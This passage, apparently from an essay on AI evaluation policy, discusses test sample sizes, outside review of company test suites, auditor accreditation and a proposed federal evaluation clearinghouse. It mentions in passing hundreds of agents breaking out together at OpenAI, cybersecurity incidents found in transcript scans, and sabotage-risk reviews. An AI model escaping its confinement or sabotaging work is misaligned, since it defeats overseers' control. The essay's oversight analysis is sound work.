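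Such a rule could, for example, set the number of attempts. The early version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. If the two were equally capable, with nine successes among the 20 attempts, the newer one would still lead by at least that much about 18% of the time. With 20 attempts each and the same success rates, the 30-point gap would be just outside the margin of error. A committee could agree once on a minimum of 20 attempts and apply it to every later range, although harder ranges may cost more per attempt.

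The method also goes out of date, but more slowly. Few people writing rules for cyber tests in 2025 would have planned for hundreds of agents breaking out together, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The group maintaining a specification would need a quick way to change one clause. Testers could follow the new clause as provisional advice during the 30-day comment period.

Cotra, who works at METR, has a deeper objection to setting standards now, which is that the science isn't ready. Cotra thinks the industry will probably need shared technical standards to manage the risk of humanity losing control of AI, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to take control, and companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence first. Competitors could then copy each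 other's methods, independent scientists could join the discussion, and readers could tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one.

This applies better to loss of control than to the virology suite, because multiple-choice questions, human baselines and sampling error are well understood, even if experts disagree about what a high score means for a real attack. For alignment tests, Cotra's order seems right, because a committee that voted on a method now might make a weak one look settled.

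### Arrangements in between

A company can keep its internal suite and let outsiders review it. Reviewers can ask for corrections, and the prospect of a review can also make the company check its own work. Anthropic found three of its four cybersecurity incidents by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts in July. Staff found the fourth in August only because they were assembling transcripts for METR and noticed a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

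The terms of a review matter. For its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version that included five passages left out of the public one. The November reviewers had access to much more, and they were free to publish their main conclusions and say where redactions affected those conclusions. For a dangerous-capability suite, the reviewer should also get a random sample of items and transcripts, rather than one the company picked.

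Companies could also hire accredited testers, who would have to prove their competence and disclose conflicts of interest. Gyges compares AI evaluators with accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audit. Gyges suspects that METR would have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic under such rules. Because the field is small, strict rules might exclude many of the people who know how to do the tests. A reasonable compromise would be to apply the strictest rules to whoever signs the verdict and let other specialists advise if they disclose their ties.

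Accreditation doesn't stop a company from choosing the accredited tester it likes best. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh address this in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). They propose a federal clearinghouse that would do four things:

1. It would oversee private AI auditing firms on the government's behalf.
2. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards.
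3. It would collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and use them to finance the auditors.
4. It would assign an auditor to each audit as a neutral intermediary.

The last two steps are the most valuable. If OpenAI wanted an audit of a virology result, the clearinghouse would pick the firm, and the firm's next job wouldn't depend on whether OpenAI liked the verdict. New firms would also have a source of income, which could gradually enlarge the small pool of testers. Public companies in the US already need auditors accredited by an independent board, and Garcia and Siegel Singh use this as one of their models.

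Some of the details need work. Companies would join voluntarily, so one that expected a bad result could stay out, as it can with NIST's AI Technology Evaluation. Garcia and Siegel Singh rely on private auditors because they worry that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. But a federal clearinghouse that accredits and assigns those auditors would also be open to political pressure. The clearinghouse should therefore assign auditors by a mechanical rule, such as a random draw among accredited firms without a conflict of interest, with a public record of every draw.

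The clearinghouse would also need a standard for accrediting auditors. An openly developed specification could supply part of that standard, including the minimum effort required, how secret items are handled and how scores are reported. Auditors could apply the specification to a lab-internal suite as easily as to a shared one, and tell readers which clauses the company had failed to meet.
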